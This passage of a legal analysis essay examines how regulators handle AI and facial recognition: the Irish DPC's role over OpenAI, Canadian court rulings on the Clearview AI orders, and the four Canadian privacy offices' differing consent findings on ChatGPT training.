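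There is little evidence that OpenAI did this on purpose. It registered OpenAI Ireland six days before the Garante's emergency order, and the court made no finding about the company's motives. OpenAI told users about the change in responsibility in late December 2023, before the Garante issued its formal allegations. Like Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok, it had ordinary business reasons for choosing Dublin, including taxes. But ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described the regulatory advantage at the time of the move, so OpenAI was presumably aware of it.

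The EDPB's guidelines prohibit this kind of choice in principle. Authorities can refuse to recognise a company's supposed main establishment if the company makes no real decisions there. This excludes a company with only a letterbox in Dublin, but not one willing to move a genuine office and some of its managers there.

How much such a choice matters depends on whether Ireland is more lenient. The privacy group noyb points out that companies had paid only 0.6% of the fines that the DPC had imposed on them. This is weak evidence of leniency, because Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and companies appeal the large ones. The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) lists appeals by Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp against fines of €225 million, €91 million, €11 million and €5.5 million. The DPC has imposed €4.04 billion in fines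 since May 2018. In 2025 it accounted for almost half of all GDPR fines by value, though nearly all of its 2025 total came from one case against TikTok.

The WhatsApp case is better evidence for the critics. The DPC had proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to inform people properly. According to PPC Land, eleven other authorities objected to the draft decision, and the EDPB required a higher fine. The DPC then imposed €225 million. The other authorities could correct the lead authority's leniency only because it had produced a draft.

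Supporters of a single decision-maker usually reply that it gives everyone certainty. A company gets one answer for the whole EU, and people in small countries benefit from a decision that their own authority might never have had the staff to reach. The Clearview cases support this argument, since each national order protected people in only one country. A Dublin subsidiary also gives authorities a company they can reach, with an office and assets inside the EU.

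I find this reply convincing when the lead authority reaches a decision. It fails when the lead doesn't, because the other authorities lose their own cases and have no draft decision to oppose. That has been the situation with OpenAI's launch so far. The DPC's limited capacity adds to the problem. In 2025 it had a budget of €29.1 million and ended the year with 295 staff to supervise many of the world's largest technology companies, as well as Irish hospitals, schools and universities. It also received 1,015 requests for assistance from other European regulators that year.

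Companies cannot choose their regulator for every law. On 14 November 2026, the Garante announced an €805 million fine against Meta's Irish company, even though the DPC leads on Meta under the GDPR. Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026) reports that the case concerned a Facebook feature that searched Android users' photo galleries for pictures they might want to post. The Garante found that Meta had done this without proper consent.

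The Garante based its €805 million fine against Meta on Italy's version of the EU's ePrivacy rules, which protect information stored on a person's device. *Italy's €805M Penalty Against Meta Platforms* (Scott, 2026) reports that the one-stop-shop does not cover these rules and that the Garante rejected Meta's argument that Ireland should have priority. Meta has said it will appeal. *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company can also settle by obeying the Garante's orders and paying half the fine.

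If the fine survives, other authorities could also use the ePrivacy rules against AI assistants that read the contents of a phone. The rules would be less useful against a company that trains a model on public web pages, since that does not involve access to anyone's device. Relying on them also brings back the problem the one-stop-shop was meant to solve, because each national authority could reach its own conclusion about the same app.

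### New deadlines from 2027

In November 2025 the EU tried to fix the lack of a deadline for the first draft by adopting Regulation 2025/2518, which adds procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases and applies from 2 April 2027. Authorities will normally have 15 months to complete an investigation, extendable by up to 12 months for the most complex cases. Simpler cases that follow a lighter cooperation procedure must be finished within 12 months.

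The regulation also requires the lead authority to send the others a summary of the key issues early in an investigation, so they can object to its scope before it is nearly finished. All authorities will use the same criteria for deciding whether a complaint is admissible. Companies and complainants get a clearer right to comment before a decision. An authority can close a case early if the company has already fixed the problem and the complainant does not object.

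Critics doubt that this will make enforcement faster. PPC Land reported in April 2025 that the draft would create about ten types of procedure and could cause further delay. An authority that misses a deadline also cannot simply hand its case to a faster authority. But the time limits will make delays visible and give complainants specific grounds for going to court.

In OpenAI's case, a 15-month limit running from 15 February 2024 would have required a result from the DPC by May 2025, or by May 2026 with the full extension. Authorities have to deal with complaints, so the limit would have helped people such as the security researcher in Poland and the five complainants in France, if their authorities had sent their cases to Dublin. But the Italian case had no complainant, so the DPC could have received the file and decided not to open an inquiry, in which case no deadline would have started.

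## December 2024 to 2026: Canadian courts review the Clearview orders

The three provincial orders of December 2021 rested on one report, but Clearview challenged each in a different court. In British Columbia, two courts have upheld the order and the commissioner's reading of the law on every point. In Alberta, a judge also upheld the order, but he found that the province's consent rules violated freedom of expression and struck some words out of a regulation. The British Columbia order therefore rests on two breaches, the lack of consent and the lack of a proper purpose, while the Alberta order now depends on the finding about purpose.

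These courts reviewed the commissioners' orders without investigating Clearview again. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (Iyer, 2026), British Columbia's Court of Appeal explains that judges apply two standards in such a case. They decide constitutional questions for themselves, such as whether a provincial law can apply to a US company at all. For the meaning of a privacy act or the terms of an order, they ask only whether the commissioner's reasons justify the result, a standard known as reasonableness. Commissioners can therefore reach different results, because two of them could read similar words differently and both be reasonable.

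### British Columbia's first ruling

The Supreme Court of British Columbia, which sits below the province's Court of Appeal, ruled against Clearview on 18 December 2024. The judge rejected Clearview's arguments that the province had no jurisdiction over it, that the pictures were publicly available, that its purpose was reasonable, and that the order was unnecessary, too broad and impossible to enforce.

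She held that collecting the faces of people in British Columbia over the internet is in itself a "real and substantial connection" to the province, the test the commissioners had used for jurisdiction. Her ruling on consent covers facial data from social media even if the user had made the profile public, according to Torys. On Clearview's purpose, she objected to the indiscriminate copying of images for a facial recognition database, Lexpert reports in *BC Supreme Court orders Clearview AI to stop collecting images of individuals*.

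### Alberta upholds its commissioner's order

Justice Colin Feasby of the Alberta Court of King's Bench ruled on 8 May 2025. He found parts of the British Columbia judgment persuasive and relied on them where the issues were the same, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Court of King's Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality* (2025).

Clearview told Feasby that it was a US company and took most of its pictures from sites hosted outside Canada. Nobody had shown where the social media companies kept their servers, but Feasby inferred that some of the images came from servers in Alberta, as the law professor Scassa explains in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*. Clearview had also given trial accounts to the Calgary and Edmonton police. It had stopped serving Alberta voluntarily and could start again, so Feasby held that its departure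 did not end the commissioner's jurisdiction.

The dispute over public information was about whether social media fell under the exemption in Alberta's regulation for information in a publication, "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper". Clearview argued that "not limited to" allowed the list to include social media. Feasby found the commissioner's narrower reading reasonable because courts usually confine a general term to things of the same kind as the examples beside it. Magazines, books and newspapers generally have editors and paying readers, which social media profiles lack.

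Feasby also accepted the commissioner's finding about Clearview's purpose, largely for the reasons in the joint report. Clearview repeated that it could not tell which faces belonged to Albertans, and Feasby replied that a company cannot use the way it runs its business as an excuse. He required Clearview to report within 50 days on the steps it had taken, including steps like those it had agreed to in Illinois, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*.

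Up to this point the two provinces' courts agreed.

### How search engines decided the constitutional question

Clearview also argued that, if the commissioner's narrow reading was correct, the law itself violated section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects freedom of expression.

Feasby thought that a bot does not express anything merely by copying pictures. But the Supreme Court of Canada had held in an earlier case, *Sharpe*, that the Charter protects the possession of expressive material, because possessing it is closely connected to forming and expressing ideas. Feasby extended this protection to gathering information when it "is part of a process that leads to the conveyance of meaning". Clearview's search results convey meaning to its customers, so the copying used to produce them qualified for Charter protection.

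The commissioner objected that mass surveillance conflicts with the values that freedom of expression serves. She cited no authority for excluding expression on that ground, and Feasby held that the Charter covers all expressive activity short of violence. Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Alberta's privacy law unconstitutionally violates freedom of expression* (2025) harshly criticizes the commissioner's argument. The argument did little to help her case, since a stronger defence of a privacy law is that it limits expression for good reasons.

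Governments can make that defence under section 1 of the Charter, using the test from *R. v. Oakes*. The law must pursue a pressing objective by means rationally connected to it, restrict the right no more than necessary, and do more good than harm. Clearview conceded that giving people some control over their personal information is a pressing objective and that requiring consent serves it, so the parties argued only about the last two requirements.

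Feasby then considered Google, whose search engine also copies pictures of people from the web, indexes them and shows them to strangers without asking anyone. Under the reading he had just upheld, Google would need the consent of everyone in Alberta whose picture it indexes. The exception depends on where information comes from, regardless of what a company does with it, so it does not distinguish a search engine from a facial recognition company.

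The commissioner pointed out that website operators can opt out of Google's index, while Clearview did not let them opt out. Feasby accepted this difference, but the rule still required Google to get consent. He reasoned that people who post a picture on an open page without using privacy settings expect search engines to find it, and sometimes post it for that reason. He concluded that the rule restricted far more expression than it needed to, and that the harm to search engines outweighed the benefit to privacy.

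Clearview won this point largely because of what the law would do to other companies. At the last stage of the *Oakes* test, courts consider a rule's overall effects, not only its effect on the party that brought the case, according to extracts from the judgment published by Sookman (2025). Google had been in a dispute with the federal commissioner over a similar issue, so the danger to search engines was not purely theoretical.

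Feasby also had a precedent. In 2013, in *UFCW Local 401*, the Supreme Court of Canada found the same Alberta act unconstitutional because it stopped a union from using recordings of people at a picket line. There too, the exception for public information was too narrow. The list of exempt sources dates from 2003, before Facebook existed, and Feasby blamed the conflict with search engines on Alberta's failure to update the list.

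### What the judge struck down

Commentators describe the result differently. Canadian Privacy Law Blog writes that the court declared sections 12, 17 and 20 of Alberta's act and section 7 of its regulation unconstitutional to the extent that they restrict reasonable uses of public internet data. McInnes Cooper refers to "a key portion" of the act. Torys (2025) says the breach lies in the text of the regulation, not in the commissioner's interpretation, but a heading in McCarthy Tétrault's summary attributes it to the interpretation.

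The confusion comes partly from the judgment itself. Clearview had asked for a declaration against sections 12, 17 and 20, and Feasby refers to "my conclusion that PIPA sections 12, 17, and 20 are unconstitutional", as quoted in MLex's *Clearview AI loses challenge to Alberta's privacy regulatory regime* (2025).

Feasby granted a narrower remedy. In the remedy paragraph, which Sookman reproduces, he struck the words "including, but not limited to, magazines, books, and newspapers" from section 7(e) of the regulation. He removed nothing from the act. Without the examples, "publication" takes its ordinary meaning, which he gave as "something that has been intentionally made public". A picture on an open web page therefore counts as a publication unless privacy settings restrict it, and a company can use it without consent.

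Feasby left in place the condition in section 7(e) that the person concerned must seem to have provided the information. Read literally, this condition still requires consent for pictures that someone else posted, and Scassa notes that there are many of these. In his own summary, however, Feasby says without qualification that images posted without privacy settings need no consent. Another court may have to reconcile the summary with the condition.

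Feasby's remedy also took more protection away from Albertans than was needed to meet his objection about search engines. He accepted that Alberta has a pressing interest in protecting pictures on social media sites whose terms preserve an expectation of limited use. An exception for search engines would have met his objection and kept the consent requirement for companies like Clearview. He preferred to delete a few words because he thought this did the least damage to what the legislature had intended, and because the government can easily amend a regulation. That choice is defensible, since it is not a judge's job to draft new exceptions.

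### Why the Alberta order survived

Feasby called Alberta's system a "belt and suspenders" approach because an organisation needs a reasonable purpose as well as consent or an exception to it. Loosening the consent requirement did not help Clearview meet the purpose requirement. He wrote that the finding that Clearview lacked a reasonable purpose did not depend on the consent issue, and he refused to quash the order.

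The Canadian Privacy Law Blog argues that the judge could have stopped there, without addressing the Charter. That is right about the order, but Clearview had separately asked the court to declare the law invalid, and upholding the order on other grounds would not have answered that request.

Companies can know in advance what a consent rule forbids, but the purpose rule requires a judgment about each organisation. Feasby stressed that his finding about Clearview does not apply to anyone else. Scassa and Sookman both think his reasoning could allow companies to copy public web pages to train AI models, an issue that the four privacy offices faced in their ChatGPT investigation.

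### The British Columbia Court of Appeal

On 18 February 2026, three judges of British Columbia's Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed Clearview's appeal. Justice Iyer's judgment is the fullest explanation so far of why a province can regulate a company that has no office and no longer has customers there.

Iyer considered the periods before and after July 2020, when Clearview left Canada, separately. Clearview accepted that marketing its service in British Columbia before that date was a sufficient connection, but argued that a business it had given up could not justify a permanent order. The court disagreed, citing *Sharp*, a 2023 Supreme Court of Canada decision. In that case, Quebec's securities regulator had sought five-year bans against people outside the province over a share scheme that had ended years earlier.

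The harder question concerned the period since July 2020, when Clearview had no clients in the province but kept collecting images of faces. Clearview relied on a 2004 judgment about music downloads, in which the Supreme Court considered the location of the content provider, the server, the intermediaries and the user. Iyer gave these factors less weight because people can now upload and download from anywhere, and companies don't have to keep servers near their offices.

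Clearview also said that it collected pictures regardless of location, so any from British Columbia were incidental. Iyer reasoned that access to the province was essential to Clearview's business, because the business depends on collecting faces worldwide and the company said it could not exclude British Columbia. The court drew support from *Equustek*, a case about Google in which the same court had held that a web crawler gathers information in British Columbia even if its owner has no staff or servers there. Two months earlier, a Vermont judge had found that having residents' pictures in Clearview's database was not enough.

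Clearview warned that on this reasoning a single photograph could subject any company in the world to British Columbia's law. Iyer answered that the case concerned systematic collection, with 30 billion images in the database by 2023, and left smaller cases open. Clearview also objected, unsuccessfully, that several regulators might pursue the same conduct. In *Sharp*, the Supreme Court had agreed with a securities regulator that overlapping enforcement is "a feature, not a flaw", because it closes gaps in protection. Canadian constitutional law thus allows several regulators to pursue one company and does not require them to agree.

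On public information, Clearview argued that British Columbia's act creates two competing rights, one for individuals and one for organisations. Iyer found no authority for this and adopted the Federal Court of Appeal's view of PIPEDA, that such a statute balances individuals' right against organisations' need. Iyer also distinguished social media, where users create most of the content, from newspapers and books, which authors write even if readers can comment on them. The regulation's other exceptions, such as telephone directories that people can refuse to appear in, are also narrow.

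On the question of purpose, Clearview argued that the commissioner had treated all commercial purposes as unreasonable and had speculated about harm. Iyer rejected both complaints. Selling a service to the police does not make law enforcement the company's purpose, and Clearview had disclaimed responsibility for what the police did with its results.

### What Illinois added

Clearview called the order's "best efforts" standard too vague to enforce. The commissioner had neither ordered the company to copy the measures it had agreed to in Illinois nor promised that copying them would be enough.

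Iyer replied that regulators often use such wording in privacy cases, and that the Supreme Court has accepted it even for breaches of the Charter. The Illinois measures showed that Clearview could filter faces by location to some extent, so it had to explain why it could not do so for British Columbia. The court faulted the company for giving no explanation. This seems a little harsh, since Clearview had told the regulators in 2021 why such filters would be incomplete, but the order does not require the filters to be complete.

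According to Iyer, the order requires Clearview to talk to the commissioner and satisfy him about what it can do. The order's exact requirements will therefore depend on a discussion that had not happened by the time of the appeal. Alberta's order also uses Illinois as its benchmark, but the two commissioners could still accept different filters.

### Why British Columbia's courts left the regulation alone

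Clearview used the Charter differently in the two provinces. In British Columbia, it argued that the commissioner should have interpreted the exception in light of freedom of expression. Canadian courts allow that kind of interpretation only if a provision is ambiguous, and both British Columbia courts found that the commissioner had seen no ambiguity. In Alberta, Clearview asked the court to declare the law invalid. That request does not require the law to be ambiguous, and a clear restriction may even be easier to challenge.

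Scassa gives more weight to the wording, and reads Feasby as relying on a slight difference between Alberta's exception and the others. The passages that Sookman quotes suggest otherwise. Feasby objected that the exception covers only certain kinds of source, which leaves search engines subject to the consent requirement. British Columbia's regulation also exempts publications "including a magazine, book or newspaper", without Alberta's words "but not limited to", and the province's Court of Appeal reads that list just as narrowly. Iyer cites Feasby's interpretation of the Alberta list in support. The same narrow reading defeated Clearview's argument on consent in British Columbia and made Alberta's regulation unconstitutional.

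The courts therefore caused this divergence, but mostly because Clearview asked them different questions. The same challenge could succeed against British Columbia's regulation. According to Canadian Privacy Law Blog, the Alberta ruling strongly suggests that PIPEDA's exception is unconstitutional too, although the ruling does not bind the federal commissioner.

### Where the cases stand

| | British Columbia | Alberta | Quebec |
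|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known judgment | Court of Appeal, 18 February 2026 | Court of King's Bench, 8 May 2025 | A 2025 decision of the Court of Québec, result unclear |
| Commissioner's order | Upheld | Upheld | Unclear |
| Exception for public information | Unchanged | Widened to cover unrestricted web pages | Unclear |
| Next step | Clearview has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal | Appeal listed for 9 October 2026 | Unclear |

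Clearview filed its application to the Supreme Court of Canada on 20 April 2026. British Columbia's privacy commissioner and attorney general responded on 20 May, and Clearview replied on 1 June. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision as of 4 June. The court chooses which appeals of this kind it hears, so it may never rule on the case.

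The date of the Alberta appeal comes from Alberta OIPC's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), which the provincial commissioner's office keeps up to date. No judgment seems to have come out by early December. Scassa wrote in May 2025 that a ruling in the Quebec case was still to come. Iyer cites a 2025 ruling in that case but does not give the outcome, and the ruling may have settled only a preliminary point.

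### What the Supreme Court could unify

A Supreme Court ruling would matter most for jurisdiction, because the constitutional test applies to every province. The courts in British Columbia and Alberta already agree on jurisdiction, so a win for the commissioner would mainly confirm their view. If Clearview won, the ruling could weaken all three orders, at least as they apply to the pictures it has collected since leaving Canada.

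The court could do less to settle the meaning of "publicly available", because finding the British Columbia commissioner's reading reasonable would not oblige another commissioner to adopt it. Quebec's law has no comparable exception for publications. The court could also leave freedom of expression aside, since Clearview did not challenge the validity of British Columbia's regulation.

That question is more likely to reach the Supreme Court through the Alberta case. If the court agreed with Feasby, the federal and British Columbia exceptions would be hard to defend, though their wording would stay in force until a government amended it or another court struck it down. If it disagreed, Alberta's consent rule would again be roughly what the joint report assumed in 2021.

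Another case, the federal commissioner's dispute with Facebook, may affect the law first. It was before the Supreme Court in October 2026, according to Canadian Privacy Law Blog (2026). Iyer followed the Federal Court of Appeal's ruling in that dispute on balancing a right against a need, so the Supreme Court could change part of the reasoning behind the British Columbia judgment without hearing Clearview's appeal.

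Only legislatures, not the courts reviewing these orders, can give the federal office the power to issue orders of its own or make the wording of the provincial statutes the same. Legislatures may also replace the words the courts have been interpreting. Scassa notes that a report on reforming Alberta's act recommends bringing provincial privacy laws closer together. At the federal level, Bill C-36 would replace the privacy part of PIPEDA.

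## May 2026: four Canadian conclusions from one ChatGPT investigation

The four Canadian offices that had investigated Clearview together began a joint investigation of ChatGPT in May 2023. They agreed that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early ChatGPT, but disagreed on whether the company's later changes had solved the problem. The report itself contains their different conclusions, whereas in the Clearview case they had shared their main conclusions and differed mostly in their orders.

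The regulators disagreed mainly about consent. OpenAI had trained its models on text about millions of people without asking them. PIPEDA lets a company infer consent from the circumstances, and the federal office decided that OpenAI could rely on inferred consent for future models. The British Columbia and Alberta acts set stricter conditions that OpenAI did not meet, and Quebec's act differs from all three.

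### How the offices investigated

The case started in April 2023, when one person complained to the federal office. A month later, that office closed the complaint, and all four offices opened investigations on their own initiative. They looked only at GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as used in ChatGPT, excluding later models, OpenAI's image and video generators, and apps that other companies had built with its technology.

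Most of the evidence came from OpenAI. According to the joint report, the company's lawyers sent extensive written submissions, and investigators interviewed employees in San Francisco, online and at the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in Gatineau, Quebec. Between November 2023 and May 2024, the investigators also tested ChatGPT in that office's laboratory as ordinary users would. They created accounts, noted which warnings appeared and when, exported their data and tried to work out whom OpenAI treated as a public figure.

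The offices also asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but the company refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The investigators therefore could not check the training data themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that the data contained personal information, and the investigators inferred from the kinds of website OpenAI had included that some of it was sensitive. They also had to rely on OpenAI's account of its later improvements, which weakens the federal office's conclusion.

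OpenAI argued that Canadian law did not apply to anything it had done before it released ChatGPT in Canada on 30 November 2022. This would have put much of the training outside the offices' jurisdiction. The offices replied that OpenAI had used data about people in Canada to build a product it then sold there, and that it still held the data.

### What each office concluded

OpenAI trained both models in two stages. In pre-training, a model processed trillions of words and learned to predict the next word or part of a word. More than 99% of this text came from public web pages, and the rest from media outlets and other licensed sources. OpenAI had removed pirated, pornographic and duplicate pages from the web data, but not social media or websites aimed at children. In fine-tuning, OpenAI adjusted the model using examples from human trainers and a selection of users' conversations.

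The offices examined seven issues:

| Issue | Federal office | British Columbia | Alberta | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate purpose and limits on collection | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | Breach, conditionally resolved |
| Consent | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach, unresolved | Breach, unresolved | Breach, unresolved |
| Openness | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | No finding |
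| Accuracy | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach in some situations | Breach | No finding |
| Access, correction and deletion | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | Breach, conditionally resolved |
| Retention | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | Breach, unresolved |
| Accountability | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | Breach, conditionally resolved |

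British Columbia and Alberta called the case as a whole unresolved. Consent is the only individual issue they called unresolved, so it is unclear whether they think OpenAI has fixed the other six.

The official documents differ on which issues remain unresolved in Quebec. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists only consent, while the Office's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) lists both consent and retention. The full report confirms the longer list. Quebec's commission found that OpenAI's retention practices still broke the province's law after the company had adopted a formal policy.

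The four offices agreed about OpenAI's purpose more than the wording of their laws gave them reason to expect. They all accepted that building a chatbot is a legitimate purpose, whereas they had rejected Clearview's purpose outright. They found that OpenAI broke the law by collecting far more personal information from the web than it needed, but they considered its training on users' conversations proportionate. A company with an acceptable purpose can comply with the law by changing its methods, so the offices had to decide which changes would be enough.

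The laws' wording differs most clearly on accuracy. PIPEDA requires personal information to be as accurate as necessary for its use, and Alberta's act requires a reasonable effort to meet that standard. British Columbia's duty applies only if a company is likely to use the information for a decision about the person or disclose it to another organisation. Quebec's duty applies only to decisions about the person, and Quebec's commission saw no evidence that ChatGPT had used false information to make such decisions.

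All four regulators based their accuracy findings on the same facts. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 70% to 80% accurate on subjects such as history and mathematics, and GPT-3.5 was on average 19 percentage points worse. OpenAI had not measured either model's accuracy about people. It later tested other models on questions about people, without web access, and they averaged 41% accuracy. GPT-5-Thinking did much better in a separate test of biographies, with a hallucination rate of 3.7% without web access and 1% with it. The federal office considered these results when it called the accuracy issue conditionally resolved.

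### Four sets of rules on consent

The four laws allow a company to do without express consent in different circumstances:

| Law | When express consent is unnecessary | Why OpenAI's web data fell short |
|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA | Consent can be implied, depending on how sensitive the information is and what people reasonably expect | The data included sensitive information, and people could not have expected this use |
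| PIPA-BC | The purpose is obvious and the person voluntarily provides the information for it, or the company gives notice and a chance to decline | OpenAI had not shown that people gave it the information for training or received a notice |
| PIPA-AB | The person voluntarily provides the information for the purpose and it is reasonable to do so, or the company gives notice and a chance to decline | The same |
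| Quebec's act | People who provide their information after the company has properly informed them consent to the stated uses | OpenAI had not documented that people were informed or, where necessary, had consented |

Quebec's law generally requires consent if a company gets information about a person from someone else. A parent or guardian must consent for a child under 14. A separate section requires privacy settings to default to the most protective option.

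The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices share guidelines under which a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, people would not expect the use, or there is a meaningful risk of significant harm. They applied these guidelines and agreed that OpenAI had lacked valid consent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Someone who reviewed a product or joined a forum ten years earlier could not have expected to help train a kind of product that did not yet exist. In many cases, someone else had posted the information, perhaps without the person's knowledge.

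OpenAI cited the Alberta judge's remark in the Clearview case that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to find their posts. The offices replied that people were used to search engines, but that ChatGPT was new in 2022 and generated its own text, some of it false.

The three offices disagreed about what would make future training lawful. Under PIPEDA, a company can strengthen its case for implied consent by removing sensitive data and by changing people's expectations, which it can do by telling the public what it does. In British Columbia and Alberta, the conditions concern what happened between the company and the person. Either the person provided the information for that purpose, or the company sent a notice and the person did not object. Both provinces' acts even have a special rule for people covered by someone else's insurance plan, which suggests that the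 legislatures wanted to list the situations themselves rather than leave them to a commissioner's judgement.

OpenAI could also have avoided the consent requirement if the web pages had counted as publicly available information, but all three offices thought this exception generally did not apply. A judge had widened Alberta's exception in 2025 but kept the condition that the person must seem to have provided the information. The Alberta office relied on this condition, which OpenAI's indiscriminate copying did not meet. Alberta's law might still allow training on pages that people clearly published about themselves.

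### One filter under four laws

OpenAI's most important change is a filter that masks personal information before training. It searches web pages, licensed data and users' conversations for details such as names and phone numbers. According to OpenAI, the filter uses context to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters, so it can mask a politician's home address but leave their office address.

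OpenAI reported that the filter found 98% to 99% of the personal information in a public benchmark, with a false positive rate of 3% to 6%. It had trained the filter on a small part of that benchmark, so the results may be worse on ordinary web pages. Even a 1% to 2% miss rate would leave 10 to 20 million of every billion personal details in the data.

Suppose someone complained about a neighbour on a public forum in 2012, naming the neighbour and mentioning an illness. OpenAI copies the page, and the filter masks the name before training. The neighbour's position differs under each law.

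Under PIPEDA, the filter matters a great deal because the federal office weighs privacy risk when it decides whether consent can be implied. A model that never processes the name poses less risk, since it is much less likely to connect the neighbour with the illness or reveal that connection to a user.

Under the British Columbia and Alberta acts, masking the neighbour's name does not establish consent. The neighbour never gave OpenAI the information and never received a notice. OpenAI still collects and keeps the original page, and both acts require consent for collection as well as use. The two offices said that OpenAI's efforts encouraged them, but that a company cannot establish consent by reducing risks or pointing to changing social expectations.

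In Quebec, the filter may have helped OpenAI on the first issue, because the commission's view of the company's purposes depended on safeguards. It did not help on consent, because a filter that works after collection does not replace the check the commission expects. Since a third party wrote the post, the commission expects OpenAI to check the context and leave the page out if it doubts that the neighbour agreed to publication.

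If the filter worked perfectly and OpenAI deleted the originals, the text used for training might no longer count as personal information. Whether it did would be a harder question for the provinces, which they did not reach. British Columbia and Alberta declined to draw a conclusion about newer models, although they said that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for scraped data. Their reasoning suggests that training the current ChatGPT was also unlawful, but they have not made that finding, so its legal status in the two provinces is uncertain.

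### The federal office's three reasons

The federal office gave three main reasons for calling the case conditionally resolved:

- The filter and OpenAI's other safeguards will significantly limit the personal information in its training data.
- People now know more about AI and have different expectations, and OpenAI's promised explanations will inform them further.
- OpenAI has retired the models it trained without these safeguards.

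The first reason is only as reliable as OpenAI's tests, which the offices could not repeat on the real data. The Alberta office was more careful about this than the federal one. Both published nearly the same summary of the case, but the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) puts "OpenAI has indicated" before its description of the safeguards, which the federal version presents as fact.

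The second reason is fairly convincing for something a person posts today. It is much weaker for the forum post from 2012, whose author could not have known about ChatGPT, and weaker still for the neighbour. The federal office acknowledged that future training data would probably still contain such information, but accepted that it might be a small part of the total. It also cited a recent Supreme Court of Canada ruling that courts should let old statutes adapt to new technology.

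Retiring the models solved only part of the problem. OpenAI withdrew GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and says it did not build its current models on them. But it kept their datasets, and the offices noted elsewhere in the report that it was still training on them. OpenAI's safeguards now apply to that training, so the third reason depends largely on the first.

The federal office added that its conclusion assumes OpenAI will keep improving its safeguards. It also said it had to balance people's privacy against freedom of expression and businesses' need to use personal information.

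### Did the federal office stretch implied consent?

All four offices attribute their different conclusions to their laws. The Canadian law professor Teresa Scassa accepts this explanation for British Columbia and Alberta, but argues in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (2026) that the federal office's version of implied consent "moves closer to fantasy". In her view, the office used implied consent as a substitute for "legitimate interests", a legal basis that PIPEDA does not have.

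The GDPR does recognize legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing personal data, and OpenAI chose that basis when it returned to Italy in 2023. A legitimate interest replaces consent, whereas implied consent is supposed to mean that the person agreed without saying so.

OpenAI's arguments support Scassa. The company told the offices that it had implied consent because AI models bring great benefits, it needs the data, it cannot notify everyone, it is reasonably open about its practices, it reduces the risks, and the balance of interests favours letting people opt out. Most of these would be good arguments for a legitimate interest, but only the company's openness has much to do with whether the neighbour in the example agreed to anything.

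The federal office's reasoning has the same problem. Earlier in the report, the three offices found that people who don't know about a practice cannot meaningfully opt out of it. The federal office then accepted implied consent for future models, even though some people in the data would still be unaware of the practice. Less data and lower risk make the practice less harmful, but they do not show that those people consented.

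However, the Federal Court of Appeal has said that PIPEDA calls for "flexibility, common sense, and pragmatism", and the act's purpose is to balance privacy against organisations' needs. British Columbia and Alberta say they took the same flexible approach and still could not reach the federal result, which supports the official explanation. A strict reading could also make it almost impossible to train a general language model lawfully in Canada, since OpenAI cannot contact everyone mentioned on the web.

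The regulators' different legal powers may also have contributed to their different conclusions. The federal office might have had to go to court if it had called the case unresolved. Scassa describes the result as a negotiated solution that probably avoided litigation, and sees real value in it. A commissioner with the power to issue orders would have had less reason to settle for OpenAI's promises.

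I think the federal office stretched the concept, although PIPEDA's wording is loose enough to make this defensible. Even a lenient commissioner would have had little room to do the same under British Columbia's act, so the regulators diverged on consent because of both the provincial acts' wording and the federal office's discretion. Scassa criticizes Parliament, for leaving the office with such an old law, more than she criticizes the office itself.

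### Where Quebec differed from the other provinces

Quebec's commission was stricter than the other offices on some points but more lenient on OpenAI's notices to users. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent to train on users' conversations, because a single notice was not enough. Quebec's commission also criticised the notices at first, but after OpenAI replied, it accepted that people with an account or the mobile app had received enough information. Its only remaining objection was to the free web version without an account, where the notice appeared after the user had sent a first message.

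But OpenAI had a problem under Quebec's law that it did not have elsewhere. Since 22 September 2023, section 9.1 has required companies that offer the public a technological service with privacy settings to provide the highest level of confidentiality by default. ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which allowed OpenAI to train on a user's conversations, was on by default.

OpenAI argued that "confidentiality" concerns disclosing information to outsiders, not using it within a company. The commission replied that the section protects information from collection to deletion. It relied on a cabinet memorandum in which the minister responsible for the bill described privacy settings as "primarily", and so not exclusively, about sharing data. It also pointed out that a trained model can reveal one user's information to another.

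The default has a large practical effect. By October 2023, a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out of training. Until April 2024, those who opted out through their account settings also lost their chat history, which the other three offices called a deceptive design. Under Quebec's rule, OpenAI would have to persuade users to opt in, and would probably have far fewer conversations to train on.

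OpenAI also argued that all the public content it used for training fell under an exception in Quebec's law for journalistic, historical and genealogical material that serves to inform the public. The commission accepted that some data licensed from news publishers might qualify, but not everything on the web. It also did not consider ChatGPT's answers journalism, because the model produces them statistically, without editorial judgement or a method for describing facts accurately and fairly.

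OpenAI asked the commission to interpret the exception in light of freedom of expression, but the commission refused. In its view, it had to determine what the statute meant and had no discretion to balance competing values. It took the same approach to the duty to inform. The federal office did cite freedom of expression when it accepted implied consent. This difference comes from how the two offices understand their role as well as from the wording of their laws.

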